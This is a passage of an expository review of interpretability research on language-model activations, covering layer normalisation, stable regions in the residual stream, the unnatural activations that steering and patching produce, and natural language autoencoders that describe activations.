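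Layer normalisation could also explain why very long vectors lead to generic answers. Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the vector but adds its result to the original. Suppose the first layers add a signal of length 1 that marks this position as the word to define, at right angles to an embedding of length L. After rescaling to length 1, the signal has length

1/√(L² + 1)

This is 0.45 for L = 2 but only 0.002 for L = 500, so later layers can hardly detect the signal. The model then generates the definition with little information about the word it is supposed to define. This mechanism is plausible, but Watkins's experiments didn't measure this signal.

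A vector near the mean has an ordinary length of about 1.7, but it contains only what the tokens have in common, so it doesn't identify any particular token.

Watkins replied that the empty string rules out a central role for layer normalisation, because that prompt contains only ordinary tokens. The example shows that a model can give the default answer without receiving an unusual vector, but not how unusual vectors lead to the same answer. Layer normalisation could still be the reason that very long vectors do.

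The generic answers at large distances resemble the reversion to a constant that Kang and colleagues found in other networks. But Watkins found that GPT-2-small, GPT-2-xl and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense and stray symbols at such distances instead.

### Stable regions inside the network

After the first layer, the vector at each position also depends on the preceding text. These internal vectors are called activations, and many more of them occur naturally than there are tokens. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens between two activations.

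They took two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token, after the first layer. Then they ran the first prompt again with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that a language model's activations fall into stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts often share a region. In one example, two prompts described a house at the end of the street and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". As the activations were moved gradually from one prompt's to the other's, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For more similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly even rate.

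They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Networks with random weights changed almost evenly along the path. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, so the models acquire the boundaries during training. The regions between boundaries are also much larger than the pieces on which a network is nearly linear. In one model, hundreds or thousands of internal units switched sign along a path that seemed to cross only one boundary.

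Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. The models were small by current standards, and most of the tests changed activations only after the first layer. In one model, changing activations after the seventh layer produced a smoother but still clear jump. The tests measured how far the output moved, but not whether the output at the boundary made sense.

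In experiments with directions, a small move may have no effect because it stays within a stable region, while a slightly larger move in the same direction crosses the region's boundary and changes the output. Finding no effect at one strength therefore doesn't show that the direction never affects the output.

### Steering outside the usual range

Researchers often test what a direction means by steering, or adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. In a related method, patching, they replace part of an activation with values from another input. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the direction represents a certain concept, but ordinary text may never produce the altered activation.

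Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching can move activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that patching enough pairs eventually produces a point outside the natural range for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

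Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on trained models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping parts of activations along learned directions. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution, by more than natural samples differed from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods. A change is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can be misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

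A toy network shows how a misleading result can arise. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, which are always equal in natural inputs. Inputs of class A give (1, 1), and inputs of class B give (−1, −1). The network's score for class A is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x − 1)

| activation | first term | second term | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), natural A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1), natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
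| (−1, 1), B with y changed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second term is zero for every natural input, and the network normally relies on x. But changing only y turns a B into an A, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses y to recognise A. The reverse test would reveal the mistake in this case, because changing y from 1 to −1 in a natural A leaves the score at 1.

The distance from natural activations doesn't identify the problem either. If the activation had a third number that didn't affect the score, changing it by 2 would move the activation just as far as changing y by 2. In a large network, nobody knows the true pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) names this lack of ground truth as a main obstacle to deciding which successful interventions worked for the right reason.

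Grant and colleagues propose reducing all such departures as a precaution. They added a penalty for unnatural activations to the method that learns which directions to swap. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate.

### How far steering moves activations

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. The theorem starts with randomly initialised networks and extends to trained ones. It concerns exact equality, so it doesn't measure how much harm steering does. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so they can be listed one by one, while the space of activations is continuous. A random step will therefore almost surely miss every activation that a prompt can produce, even if the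 step is far too small to affect the output.

The size of the step is more informative. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, adding them and rescaling the sum to the activation's original length reduces the original content to 71 per cent of its strength. A steering vector three times as long reduces it to 32 per cent. Stronger steering can therefore make the desired concept more prominent but the text less fluent.

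The same paper tries to repair steered activations with a diffusion model trained on natural ones. The model starts denoising partway through, from the steered activation instead of pure noise, so that the result becomes more natural but keeps much of its meaning.

The theory in *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from their usual range, and that later layers then decode them less reliably. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using activations that represent a probability distribution and lie along a curve as the distribution's mean changes from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line gave predictions far from the intended distributions, while following the curve kept them much closer. The experiment can show that the straight direction failed because the target distributions are known, but the correct output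 is much harder to determine for a concept such as honesty.

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour. The claim that the model normally uses the direction for the same purpose also requires evidence from unaltered activations, for example that they vary along the direction when the concept is present and that later layers respond to that variation.

### Putting activations into words

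In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe activations rather than change them. The model receives an activation in place of a token embedding and writes a description of it. A second model, trained together with the first, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.

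Both models start as copies of the model under study. Without prior training, the first produced nonsense because it had never received an activation from a deeper layer as if it were a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained it first on summaries of the texts that the activations came from. Its descriptions became readable but still contained invented details.

The researchers studied these invented details by describing activations from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as it read ordinary text. A second language model extracted the descriptions' claims about the text and checked them, with occasional errors. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the passage's subject,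 much like the text VAE's fluent reviews of the wrong restaurant.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and removing a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims reliably, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Repetition was a more useful sign of whether a claim was true, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

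Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the original text, but they couldn't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. They also warn that the model writing the descriptions may include inferences of its own that aren't in the activation.
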